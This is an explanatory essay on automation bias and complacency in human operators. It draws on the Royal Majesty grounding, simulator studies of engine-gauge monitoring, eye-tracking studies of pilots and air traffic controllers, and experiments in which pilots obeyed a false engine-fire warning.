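# Why people follow wrong automated advice: unchecked, unseen and discounted evidence

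## Automation bias and three ways of accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The aid may be an autopilot, a navigation display, a program that warns doctors about drug interactions, or a model that ranks job applicants. People use these aids because they are usually right. Research on automation bias covers cases where the aid is wrong and the user follows it despite having the means to discover the error.

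### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. The weather was clear and the sea calm. Her officers believed she was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes further east. Nobody was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took testimony and tested the equipment. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), found that the trouble began with a cable problem.

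About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart at its connector. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without allowing for wind or current. The receiver marked the change with one second of chirps and two small abbreviations on its screen, SOL and DR, which stayed there for the rest of the voyage. It stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions because its makers had not programmed it to check the flag that marked them as invalid. For more than 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest while the map display showed it on track.

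The crew did have an alarm for bad position data. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm stayed silent. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots were not an independent check.

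The bridge had one independent source of position, Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land. It showed the ship's true position after the grounding. The second officer, who had the last watch, testified that he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer, who had the watch before him, testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with what happened at about 18:45, when he picked up a buoy on the radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the shipping lanes. The NTSB thought it was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. If so, the ship was already far off course, and it could not have drifted that far in the 45 minutes since his last comparison. The investigators found no sign that Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded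 that nobody was deliberately comparing the two systems.

Closer to land there were more signs that the ship was off course, but the officers were, in the NTSB's words, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". The chief officer could not confirm his buoy by eye because of glare from the setting sun, and he did not tell the master this. After the second officer took over at 20:00, lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. His radar was on its 6-mile range, and the 12-mile range would have shown him Nantucket. The depth alarm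 might have warned him as much as 40 minutes ahead, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, followed by inadequate training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. An accident report cannot establish what the officers attended to, because the ship's automatic log recorded course and speed but no instrument recorded where anyone looked. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters SOL and DR, although they knew what the letters meant and read coordinates off the same small screen every hour. The investigators plausibly inferred that the officers had read the numbers without attending to the messages. But the officers had also seen the messages many times before, during short, harmless GPS dropouts, and the NTSB thought they had perhaps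 learned to pay them little attention. An officer who noticed the letters and ignored them would have had good reason to deny it at a hearing.

We also cannot tell from a single accident how many crews skip the same check and arrive safely, or whether these officers would have been more alert on a bridge with older equipment.

### Errors, monitoring and attention

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not report it, as when a driver changes lanes into another car because the blind-spot warning did not light up. A commission error is an action that follows wrong automated advice, as when a driver obeys the satnav and turns past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made something like both errors. They did nothing about the lost signal because no alarm alerted them to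 it, and they kept to a course that looked correct on a wrong map. The NTSB described the omission using a term that Wiener and Curry introduced in 1980, primary/backup inversion, in which the crew comes to treat the backup alarm as the main indicator and stops reading the instrument itself.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the task requires, and so missing its failures. The idea comes from research on people who supervise machines that run by themselves, typically pilots with an autopilot, whereas automation bias at first concerned aids that give advice. Someone who accepts an aid's diagnosis without checking it shows both, because they have also monitored too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both, treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

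In either case, the user's monitoring should include the raw data, which are readings or records that the user can consult independently of the aid. On the *Royal Majesty*, the raw data were the Loran-C position, the depth under the keel and the lights that the lookouts reported. Verification, or cross-checking, means comparing the aid's output with the raw data before accepting that output.

Psychologists commonly describe attention as a limited resource that a person divides among tasks. Someone with several things to do at once has to watch some of them less closely, and an automated system that has always worked is an obvious candidate. The 2010 review found complacency under these conditions, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The *Royal Majesty* fits this description rather badly. The NTSB described the officers' job as passively watching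 a system that did the work, and the autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest in it. Attention can also be available but go unused because nothing seems to call for it, and it would be a stretch to blame that on limited capacity.

People can look at something without taking it in. Overt attention is where the eyes or the mouse clicks go, and covert attention is what the mind processes. The two usually coincide, but most people have glanced at a watch and then had to look again when somebody asked them the time. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. For example, a driver at a junction who is searching for a gap between cars may pull out in front of a motorcyclist who was visible all along.

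An officer who copies the latitude and longitude from a screen but misses the letters SOL and DR on it may be showing inattentional blindness. The letters may also just have been hard to see. The NTSB noted that they were much smaller than the normal status information, and even a careful observer can miss a signal that is faint enough.

### Why people lean on the aid

Early work on automation bias proposed three causes. One is that relying on an aid saves mental effort. Mosier and Skitka, who introduced the concept in 1996, described users who take an aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*, 2010). A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and following the aid is one that takes little effort and mostly works.

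Another proposed cause is that people treat the machine as an authority with better knowledge or analysis than their own. The officers' testimony suggested that they believed the GPS was superior to the other position instruments aboard, and they had grounds for this after three and a half years of good service. People may also share responsibility with the machine, much as members of a team put in less effort when they know that others are covering the same job. The master of the *Royal Majesty* said he did not verify the position himself because his officers had reported the buoys and the map showed the ship on her track. He was relying on both people and a machine, and it is unclear from the testimony which influenced him more.

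These causes may explain why someone relies on an aid, but they don't show where, between the display and the decision, the contrary evidence was lost. A user who believes in the machine's authority might never look at the raw data, or might look, see the conflict and discount the data. A user who wants to save effort normally skips checks, but can also carry them out without thinking about the results.

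### Three routes to a commission error

Reichenbach and colleagues report that in 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick named two ways a user can make a commission error. The user either does not seek out the information that would confirm or refute the advice, or sees that information but discounts it. Reichenbach and colleagues counted such cases in an experiment with a simulated spacecraft and added a third way, in which the user consults the information without taking it in. To tell the three apart, an observer needs a record of what the user opened, noticed and decided.

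*Incomplete cross-checking* is accepting advice without consulting all the raw data needed to test it. It is withdrawn attention that shows in the user's behavior, and is the easiest of the three to establish. The observer needs a list, fixed in advance, of the readings that would test the advice, and a log of which ones the user opened before deciding. Paper charts and ordinary instrument panels do not record this, but an experimenter can do so by hiding each reading until the user clicks on it. A case counts as incomplete cross-checking if the user accepted wrong advice without opening every reading on the list.

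The log records that a user skipped a reading, but not why. The user may have been overloaded, trusted the aid, or not known that the reading mattered. A user who skipped one reading may also have opened another that already pointed to the fault, and either missed the evidence or dismissed it. Sorting users by what they left unopened puts all these cases in the same group.

*Looking-but-not-seeing* is consulting the contradictory data without processing it attentively enough to notice the contradiction. The log records that the user opened every reading, but not what the user noticed. To find that out, the observer usually stops the task right after the decision and asks what the readings were and how they related to one another. A user who opened everything, accepted the wrong advice and cannot say what the readings showed goes into this group.

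The weakness of asking afterwards is that a user who cannot report a reading may never have taken it in, or may have forgotten it within a minute. Asking people who rejected the wrong advice the same questions helps. If they had also forgotten the readings, failure to recall them would be very weak evidence of inattention.

*Discounting* means the user notices the contradictory data but gives it too little weight against the aid's advice. The log is complete and the user can report the conflicting readings correctly, but still follows the aid. Strictly, the observer should also establish that the user understood the conflict, because someone who can report a low flow rate without knowing that it rules out the aid's diagnosis has a gap in training.

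Saying that a user gave evidence "too little weight" also requires a standard. Suppose an aid is right 95 times in 100, and a noisy gauge contradicts it every time it is wrong and one time in ten when it is right. In 1,000 cases, the gauge will contradict 50 wrong answers and 95 right ones. A user who sides with the aid after a contradiction will therefore be right about two times in three, and it would be unfair to call that a bias. Experimenters can avoid this problem by designing tasks in which anyone who has read and understood the raw data knows the aid is wrong. Outside the laboratory, raw data are rarely that conclusive.

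Incomplete cross-checking and looking-but-not-seeing both concern attention, because the person deciding never properly takes in the contradiction. Discounting concerns how people weigh evidence. Someone who discounts the evidence has noticed the conflict and can describe it but still prefers the aid, so a shortage of attention cannot fully explain their choice.

The *Royal Majesty* case may include an example of each way of accepting wrong advice, though none is proven. By his own account, the second officer did not check Loran-C, which would be incomplete cross-checking, but no log confirms this. His failure to register the letters SOL and DR on the GPS receiver seems to be a case of looking-but-not-seeing. The lookouts' reports are ambiguous, since an officer can acknowledge a report out of habit and hardly hear it. The missing buoy comes closest to discounting, because he knew that he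 had not seen it and found a reason to believe the GPS. Larger letters on the receiver might have alerted him to the lost signal, but he already knew about the buoy without a display.

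## Engine gauges monitored alongside other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether automation makes people worse at monitoring. They gave participants similar failures to find under different conditions in a flight simulation on a desktop computer, and counted how many the participants caught. They presented the result as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

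### Two tasks by hand and one on automatic

The 40 participants worked on a simulation with three tasks. In the tracking task, they steered a drifting marker back to its target, roughly as a pilot holds an aircraft on course. In the fuel task, they kept the tanks at the required levels. The third task was to watch engine gauges for malfunctions, and an automated routine did most of this for them. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to spot it and respond. The experiment ran for four 30-minute sessions.

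The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for the rest.

Participants whose routine had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine had variable reliability caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation, so one group probably wasn't better at the task to begin with. The constant-reliability group also included people whose routine missed more than 40% of malfunctions throughout, so the study wasn't simply comparing good aids with bad ones. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent.

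When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly every failure, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

That result shows that the malfunctions were visible enough, that people knew what one looked like, and that a steady routine did not by itself stop them from watching. The other two tasks made the difference, but their load alone does not explain the misses. Participants with variable reliability also had to steer and manage fuel, and they still caught 82% of the malfunctions. The two tasks evidently left enough attention for decent monitoring, which people with a constant routine did not use to watch the gauges.

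The argument that people withdrew their attention from the gauges depends on both comparisons. Overload could explain why people missed more when they had more to do, but not why they missed more with a constant routine. Boredom, or a belief that the routine needed no help, could explain the second result, but either should also have made people miss more when the gauges were the only task. Together, the results suggest that people turned their attention to the manual tasks and, with the constant routine, had no reason to return it to the gauges.

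A detection rate of 33% may be less bad than it looks, because it covers only the malfunctions that the automated routine misses. The better routine detects about 88 malfunctions in 100. If the 33% rate holds for people using that routine, they catch about 4 of the other 12 and miss 8. Detection rates alone do not show whether these people monitor too little, because that depends on how much monitoring such a routine warrants.

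### An earlier experiment that did not find the effect

Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone had looked for complacency in a simulated radar room and found none (*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 1989). They worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning to give air traffic controllers computer aids that would warn of possible conflicts between aircraft.

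Their 40 students each watched 16 aircraft moving along two flight paths for two hours and looked for pairs at the same altitude on the same path. The radar itself did not mark these pairs, so students had to keep comparing altitude numbers to find them. Half the students had an aid that displayed a message when it detected a pair. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs in a session, one in the first half-hour and one near the end, so it was about as reliable as the better routine of 1993.

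The aid missed two pairs for each of the 20 students who used it, and they found 35 of those 40. The students without an aid found 36 of the same 40. The two groups rated their own effort and attentiveness similarly.

The aided students took 28 seconds on average to find the first pair that the aid missed, twice as long as the 14 seconds the unaided students took. For the last pair, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, which did not differ significantly. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite pattern, with the aided students falling further behind as the session went on. The aided students hardly got faster, but the gap closed because the unaided students slowed down, as people on this task usually do after an hour or two of comparing numbers. The study therefore found no significant difference at the end of the session partly because the unaided students were tired.

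Thackray and Touchstone thought motivation might explain why they had found so little. They had told the aided students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that backing it up was an important part of their job. In their experience, students also took these simulations seriously. They cautioned against generalising from relatively short sessions to controllers who use far more reliable equipment.

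The prevailing explanation in later work was that the students had no competing task. They also had to look for three Xs in place of an altitude, but this meant scanning the same altitudes they were already monitoring, so it didn't draw them away from the radar. The 1993 experiments support this explanation better than the contrast between two laboratories does, because Parasuraman and colleagues added and removed the competing tasks while keeping the gauges the same.

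The two laboratories also gave participants different amounts of time to detect a failure. A pair of aircraft stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds before it counted as missed, whereas participants in a later version of the gauge task had 10 seconds to respond. Many of the students who eventually found the first pair would have been counted as missing it under a 10-second limit, so the longer deadline may explain some of the apparently good monitoring in 1989.

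### Rarer failures, a better position, more practice

*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* again found the difference between constant and variable reliability, this time in 24 people who were not pilots. Other experiments tested whether the misses would disappear under different conditions, or whether they were an artefact of the laboratory.

The original experiment used a routine that missed one engine malfunction in eight, and no airline would fly with one that unreliable. Realistic aids fail so rarely that an operator may go through many shifts without a failure. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to this by allowing a single failure per session, and people again missed it more often when they had other tasks. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested people on a single failure, over three sessions in which they flew by hand and watched several aircraft displays.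 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* counts their result as a replication. A single failure is closer to real operations, but it gives only one hit or miss per person, which is a poor basis for judging how closely that person was watching.

Another objection is that people may have missed malfunctions because the gauges were at the edge of their vision, off to one side of the manual tasks. The three researchers of 1993 moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (Singh, Singh and Saha, 2007) reports that neither this change nor laying the gauges over the tracking task improved detection. The experiment with central gauges had only six people in each reliability condition, but it reproduced the earlier pattern of poor monitoring when reliability was constant and good monitoring when it varied.

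Singh and colleagues tested whether practice would help. They gave 80 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automated gauges, then two 30-minute test sessions. Participants caught 49% of failures after the shorter training and 51% after the longer. The extra half-hour therefore made almost no difference to detection, though it did make people respond faster and manage fuel better. As in 1993, participants caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant (41%) than when it varied (59%), but the gap was much smaller. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points, so the apparent complacency did not affect everyone equally.

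Singh and colleagues gave participants conflicting instructions. They told them to pay attention only to tracking and fuel management, but also told them that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. This may have lowered detection in every group. It also makes the failure of the extra training less informative, because practice is unlikely to stop people from doing what they were told.

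The effect of variable reliability is also harder to isolate in the later experiments. Singh and colleagues kept the constant routine at 87.5% reliability and alternated the variable one between 87.5% and 56.25%. The variable routine missed 28% of malfunctions on average and the constant one 12.5%, so participants with the variable routine had more than twice as many missed malfunctions to find. They may have watched more closely because the routine failed more often, rather than because its reliability varied. The experiment with the central gauges has the same problem. The original experiment avoids most or all of this problem because some of its participants had a routine that was constantly poor.

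In Singh and colleagues' experiment, participants with the variable routine also raised more false alarms. Someone who presses the key at the slightest suspicion will catch more real malfunctions without watching any more closely. This readiness to respond could explain part of the 18-point gap, but the published averages are not enough to determine how much.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Pilots, who have spent years learning to scan instruments, can therefore still miss failures, though they may miss fewer than students do. Pilots and students in a simulator also know that nobody will be hurt if they miss an engine fault.

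### Spare attention

If people neglect the gauges because they need their attention elsewhere, they should steer or manage fuel better than people who don't neglect them. The follow-ups do not show this. In the experiment with the central gauges, the researchers found no sign that people were trading performance on one task against another. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, participants with the constant routine missed more failures than participants with the variable one, but were no better at tracking or fuel management.

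The tracking and fuel scores may be too coarse to show the effect of a few extra glances at the gauges. If they are not, the people with the constant routine could have watched the gauges more closely without doing worse on their other tasks, and limited attention only loosely explains their misses. The single-task condition showed that competing tasks matter, but they seem to give people something more pressing to look at well before they run out of capacity.

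Workload ratings also suggest that overload does not explain the missed failures. Singh and colleagues asked participants to rate the demands on them before and after the test sessions. On a 100-point scale, average mental demand fell from 79 to 73 and effort from 74 to 67, while satisfaction with their own performance rose from 60 to 76. Over the same period, detection of failures declined in three of the four groups. These ratings are averages over all participants, so they do not show whether the people whose workload fell the most also missed the most failures.

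### Where people looked

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured responses to failures and inferred attention from them, without recording where people looked. A participant who missed a malfunction may never have glanced at the gauge, or may have glanced at it without registering the reading. The participant might even have seen the needle out of range and waited for the routine to deal with it, which would be a kind of discounting.

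The misses were also all omission errors, because the routine never reported a failure in a healthy engine or recommended a wrong action. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* tests the two kinds of failure separately in a simulated process-control task, using missing advice to test complacency and incorrect advice to test automation bias. Incorrect advice at least prompts a person to look at the matter, whereas nothing in the gauge task signalled when to check. The 33% therefore can't be assumed to hold for people who receive a wrong diagnosis.

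A detection rate alone doesn't show whether a participant missed malfunctions because they didn't look at the gauges or because they looked without noticing. Suppose each malfunction lasts 10 seconds. A participant who glances briefly at the gauges every 30 seconds, and notices every fault they look at, will catch 33% of the malfunctions. Another participant glances every 12 seconds and so looks at 83% of the malfunctions, but notices only two in five of those, and also catches 33%. Looking more often would help the first participant but hardly help the second, and we would need a record of their eye movements to tell the two apart.

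## Pilots and controllers who looked at the display and missed the problem

An eye tracker films a person's eyes to measure where they are looking. It records fixations, the pauses of a fraction of a second when the eye rests on one spot and can take in detail.

### Controllers who looked less at the radar

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers and pilots would share decisions. An automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts, where two aircraft were on course to come too close together. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved performance and reduced mental workload. In the second experiment, the aid failed once, and the controllers had to find the conflict on the radar themselves. They were better at finding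 it when they worked without the aid than when they had the aid and it failed.

The controllers who missed the conflict had made fewer fixations on the radar than those who caught it. The radar showed the raw data, so these controllers seem to have withdrawn attention from the data itself. Overload is an unlikely explanation, because an aid that lightens the workload should leave controllers with more attention for the radar.

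A low fixation count may partly result from missing the conflict, though. A controller who suspects that two aircraft are converging will look back at them several times to make sure, which adds to the count. Controllers who caught the conflict could therefore have more fixations even if everyone had scanned the radar equally well beforehand. Only fixations from before anyone noticed the conflict would avoid this problem.

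Even controllers who diligently check the aid's warnings may neglect the rest of the radar. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why, in 2011 and 2012, aircraft over Sweden had come closer together than the rules allow although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They tracked controllers' eyes in the field and suggested that time spent examining the tool's potential conflicts may leave less time for finding conflicts unaided.

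Pilots can look less at an instrument without neglecting it. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, recorded the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator and found that they spent significantly less time looking at the instrument that shows the aircraft's pitch and bank when the autopilot was on. Pilots need that instrument to steer by hand, so they can reasonably look at it less when the autopilot steers. It is hard to say how much less, because there are significant gaps in knowledge about effective scanning, as Sarter (2024) found in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration.

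### Gauges in the line of sight

Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) placed the engine gauges over the tracking task, so participants' eyes had to pass over the gauges as they steered. Participants should therefore no longer have missed malfunctions by looking elsewhere, but they still monitored the gauges less well under automation than under manual control.

Two overlapping displays are probably harder to read than two separate ones, but they overlapped in both the manual and automated conditions, so the clutter cannot easily explain why people did worse with automation. The result suggests that some of the drop in performance happens after people's eyes have reached the right part of the screen.

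The result does not prove that participants looked straight at the faulty gauge. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so someone following a marker on one side of the display may see a gauge on the other side only as a blur. Still, gaze alone can explain the result only if automation changes where people look even within this small area. That is possible, but it seems more likely that people sometimes looked without paying attention.

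Automation also leaves people fewer faults to find, and people who rarely find a fault may become slower to believe they are seeing one. They would then miss more faults even if they watched the gauges just as attentively, so attention may not explain the whole difference between the two conditions.

### A wrong mode on the flight display

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found airline pilots who looked at a problem and did not correct it. The researchers studied how pilots keep track of autopilot modes, the settings that determine what the automation will do next. Abbreviations on the pilot's main display show which modes are active. A pilot who is wrong about the mode may expect the aircraft to slow down or descend when it will not.

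Mumaw (2000) described the experiment in *What's it doing now?*, presented at a symposium in London before the results were in. Mumaw, who was working on aviation safety at Boeing, wanted to know whether monitoring fails because pilots scan their instruments poorly or because they understand too little about the system to know what to expect.

Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines took part, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator, using an airline's actual checklists and procedures. An experimenter played the other pilot, and someone in another room played air traffic control.

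The researchers planted a series of problems along the route. Several happen on real flights, such as a late runway change or a new cruising altitude, and required the pilots to restore the right automation settings. The researchers also artificially changed the mode labels at three points to see whether the pilots would notice. After the flight, they tested the pilots' understanding of the automation.

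Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that very few of the pilots who fixated the planted mode problems went on to correct them. In one event, the aircraft was cruising in a vertical navigation mode called VNAV ALT, but it had to be in another mode, VNAV PTH, to begin its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots had the aircraft in VNAV PTH in time. Nine of the other 16 fixated the VNAV ALT label and did nothing about it. When their aircraft failed to descend, many of the pilots were surprised and did not understand why.

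This leaves seven pilots who apparently never looked at the label while it was wrong. Getting them to look might not have helped much. If the four pilots who corrected the mode all looked at the label, then 13 pilots looked and four of them acted. At that rate, only about two of the remaining seven would have corrected the mode. These are small numbers from a single event, but they are some evidence that better scanning alone would not fix the problem.

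The nine pilots who looked and did nothing may have had different reasons. Both labels begin with VNAV, so a pilot who glanced up to confirm that vertical navigation was on may have read only those four letters. That would be looking-but-not-seeing. Other pilots may have read the whole label without knowing what the mode would do. Mumaw and Billman leave both possibilities open, and the original study found evidence of both shallow processing and gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Limited attention does not explain a gap in knowledge, because a pilot who does not know what the mode does could read the label carefully and still not see a problem.

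A pilot may also have read the label, understood it, and trusted the computer to change modes before the descent. This would be close to discounting the evidence. The pilots' surprise does not rule this out, because a pilot who trusted the computer would also have been surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

The VNAV ALT label was accurate, however, and the aircraft did what that mode makes it do, so none of these pilots was following wrong advice. They made an omission error by not changing a setting they needed to change. The automation's own display showed the problem, whereas a user given a mistaken diagnosis has to compare it with separate readings to find the error.

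### A gorilla in a lung scan

People also overlook things in plain view when no automation is involved. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), viewers followed one part of the action in a video while a person in a gorilla suit walked through the scene. Almost half of them did not notice the gorilla.

Those viewers were doing an unfamiliar task, and experts might do better in their own field. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

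These radiologists were skilled and searching actively, and no program had told them that the scan was clear. Yet most of those who missed the gorilla had looked in the right place. A pilot who looks at a wrong mode label without noticing it may therefore be showing an ordinary limit of attention that exists with or without an autopilot.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody had asked the radiologists to look for gorillas, so they could miss one and still do their task well. Operators are supposed to notice a wrong mode or an abnormal engine reading. The study shows that people can look directly at something very large without noticing it, but it is a poor guide to how often they overlook something that matters to their task.

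Mumaw and Billman describe a case closer to the pilots' situation, the crash of Spanair flight 5022. A visual check before take-off was meant to confirm that the flaps were extended, but it did not reveal that the setting was wrong, even though the flaps were highly relevant to the task. No eye tracker was running in that cockpit, so we can only infer that a pilot looked at the setting and failed to see that it was wrong.

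Automation may make inattentional blindness more likely by changing what people expect. According to Mumaw and Billman, this blindness can occur when a task or an expectation strongly directs attention. When an aid has been right for hours, its user has good reason to expect the next reading to be normal, and may miss an abnormal one. An aid that offers a diagnosis could have a stronger effect. A user who has just read that a valve is leaking will probably look for signs of a leak, and may overlook a reading that points to a broken sensor.

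People who supervise automation also get less feedback on how well they are reading the instruments. A pilot flying by hand who misreads the altitude will soon find the aircraft at the wrong altitude. A pilot who makes the same mistake while checking an autopilot usually suffers no consequences, because the autopilot is flying correctly. The pilot can therefore get into the habit of checking carelessly without noticing.

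These mechanisms are plausible, but the pilot study cannot test them. All 20 pilots flew with the automation, so the study cannot show how often pilots with less reason to trust the system would overlook a label they had looked at. The overlaid-gauge experiment comes closer because people monitored the same display with and without automation. A stricter version would also record eye movements and compare only the people who had looked at the faulty gauge.

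### What a fixation leaves open

A pilot can look at a display while thinking about something else. Casner and Schooler (2015), cited by Mumaw and Billman, found that pilots sometimes let their thoughts wander while monitoring. An eye tracker would record a pilot as looking at the altitude even if the pilot were thinking about a holiday or working out a complicated radio instruction. Casner and Schooler also found that pilots have some control over mind-wandering and may stop it for a short period they know is important. This helps little when an automated aid fails, because nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

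The length of a fixation may not show how thoroughly someone has processed a reading, because a brief look at a mode label could come from either an expert or a careless pilot. Some researchers treat fixations of more than 240 milliseconds as a sign of deeper processing and those of around 100 milliseconds as searching. But other studies suggest that skilled pilots make short fixations because they can take in what they need more quickly.

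Eye trackers have limited precision. An error of one degree shifts the estimated gaze point by about 1.2 centimetres on a display 70 centimetres away. This hardly matters when checking whether someone looked at a radar screen, but mode labels sit side by side, so the same error could assign a glance to the wrong label.

Summary measures can also hide whether a controller looked at the relevant aircraft. A controller might look at the radar hundreds of times in a session but never at the two aircraft that are about to conflict. The total number of looks and the percentage of time spent on the radar would still be high. To find out whether the controller had a chance to notice the conflict, researchers need to know whether the controller looked at that pair after it began to converge and before it was too late.

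People can know something about what they have not fixated. Pilots can pick up movement at the edge of their vision, such as a rapidly changing altitude scale or the other pilot reaching for a control. They often then look directly at it, but the eye tracker cannot record what prompted them. Peripheral vision is much less useful for reading small letters, so a pilot who never fixated VNAV ALT probably did not know it was there. A controller may have a fair idea of where the aircraft are without having looked at each one, but would still need to look directly at the altitude figures to know whether two aircraft were at the same height.

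Researchers can also ask people what they noticed, but people forget. Wolfe, one of the three researchers in the radiologist study, had argued in 1999 that some apparent cases of inattentional blindness might be "inattentional amnesia", in which people see something briefly but do not retain it. A radiologist who consciously noticed a gorilla in a patient's lung would be unlikely to forget it within minutes, but a number that looked unremarkable is much easier to forget.

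Researchers can reduce the role of memory by hiding the display during the task and immediately asking for a reading. But people who expect such questions may start watching the display to answer them instead of monitoring it as they normally would.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the pilot's actions may be the best measure. A pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH in good time has very probably seen the label and understood it. If the pilot does nothing, the failure could have happened at any point. The pilot may even have noticed the wrong mode, decided to change it nearer the descent, and then forgotten.

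The test after the flight helps separate some of these cases. If a pilot looked at the VNAV ALT label and took no action, but could later explain that the aircraft will not start its descent in that mode, the pilot had the knowledge and may well have failed to take in the label. A pilot with the same eye movements who answered the question wrongly may have read the label but not known what it meant.

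## False warnings obeyed against the instruments

Unlike the pilots who overlooked the wrong mode label, the professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) received bad advice. The paper describes how they responded to a false warning that no other instrument supported.

### An engine fire that only the computer reported

The pilots flew simulated trips between Los Angeles and San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. On one flight, the crew alerting system displayed a false warning of an engine fire on its screen. The other instruments showed no sign of a fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire.

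Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some of the pilots who missed the mode label may not have known what the mode did. Ignorance is a poor explanation for obeying the false fire warning, because the pilots who did so could state the rule they had just broken. But they stated it when they had time to think, in answer to a question that strongly prompted it, and they may not have thought of it with the warning on the screen.

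The evidence against the message was also easy to overlook. No instrument showed anything alarming, so to doubt the fire, a pilot had to notice that several expected signs of it were missing, which is harder than noticing a needle in the red.

### Indications that were not there

When the pilots described how they had reached their decision, 67% recalled at least one other indication of fire, though the simulator had shown none. Mosier and colleagues used the term "phantom memory" for this recall of cues the pilots would have expected with a real fire.

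A pilot could form such a memory in several ways. He may never have looked at the other indicators, and later filled the gap with what an engine fire normally looks like (incomplete cross-checking). He may have looked while already convinced of the fire, and mistaken a normal reading for an abnormal one (a form of looking-but-not-seeing). Or he may have seen that nothing supported the message, shut the engine down anyway, and later remembered the episode in a way that fitted the rule (discounting).

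Phantom memory is evidence against discounting only if the pilots already held the false belief when they acted. A pilot who thinks he has seen a second sign of fire isn't knowingly overruling any evidence. If the memory formed later, it doesn't show what he knew at the time. Hardly any pilots rejected the warning, so there were too few to serve as a comparison.

The finding shows that a pilot who says "I checked, and there was a second indication" may be sincere but wrong. Researchers therefore can't rely on people's own accounts to establish what they looked at. Later experiments with a simulated spacecraft also found this kind of false recall.

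### Paper and electronic checklists

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had crews in a simulator work out which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut that one down. Some crews used a traditional paper checklist and others used one of two electronic versions. According to Aviation Today, 75% of crews whose checklist sensed the state of the aircraft's systems by itself shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews using paper. Those percentages could come from as few as four crews in each group, a difference of only two crews, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

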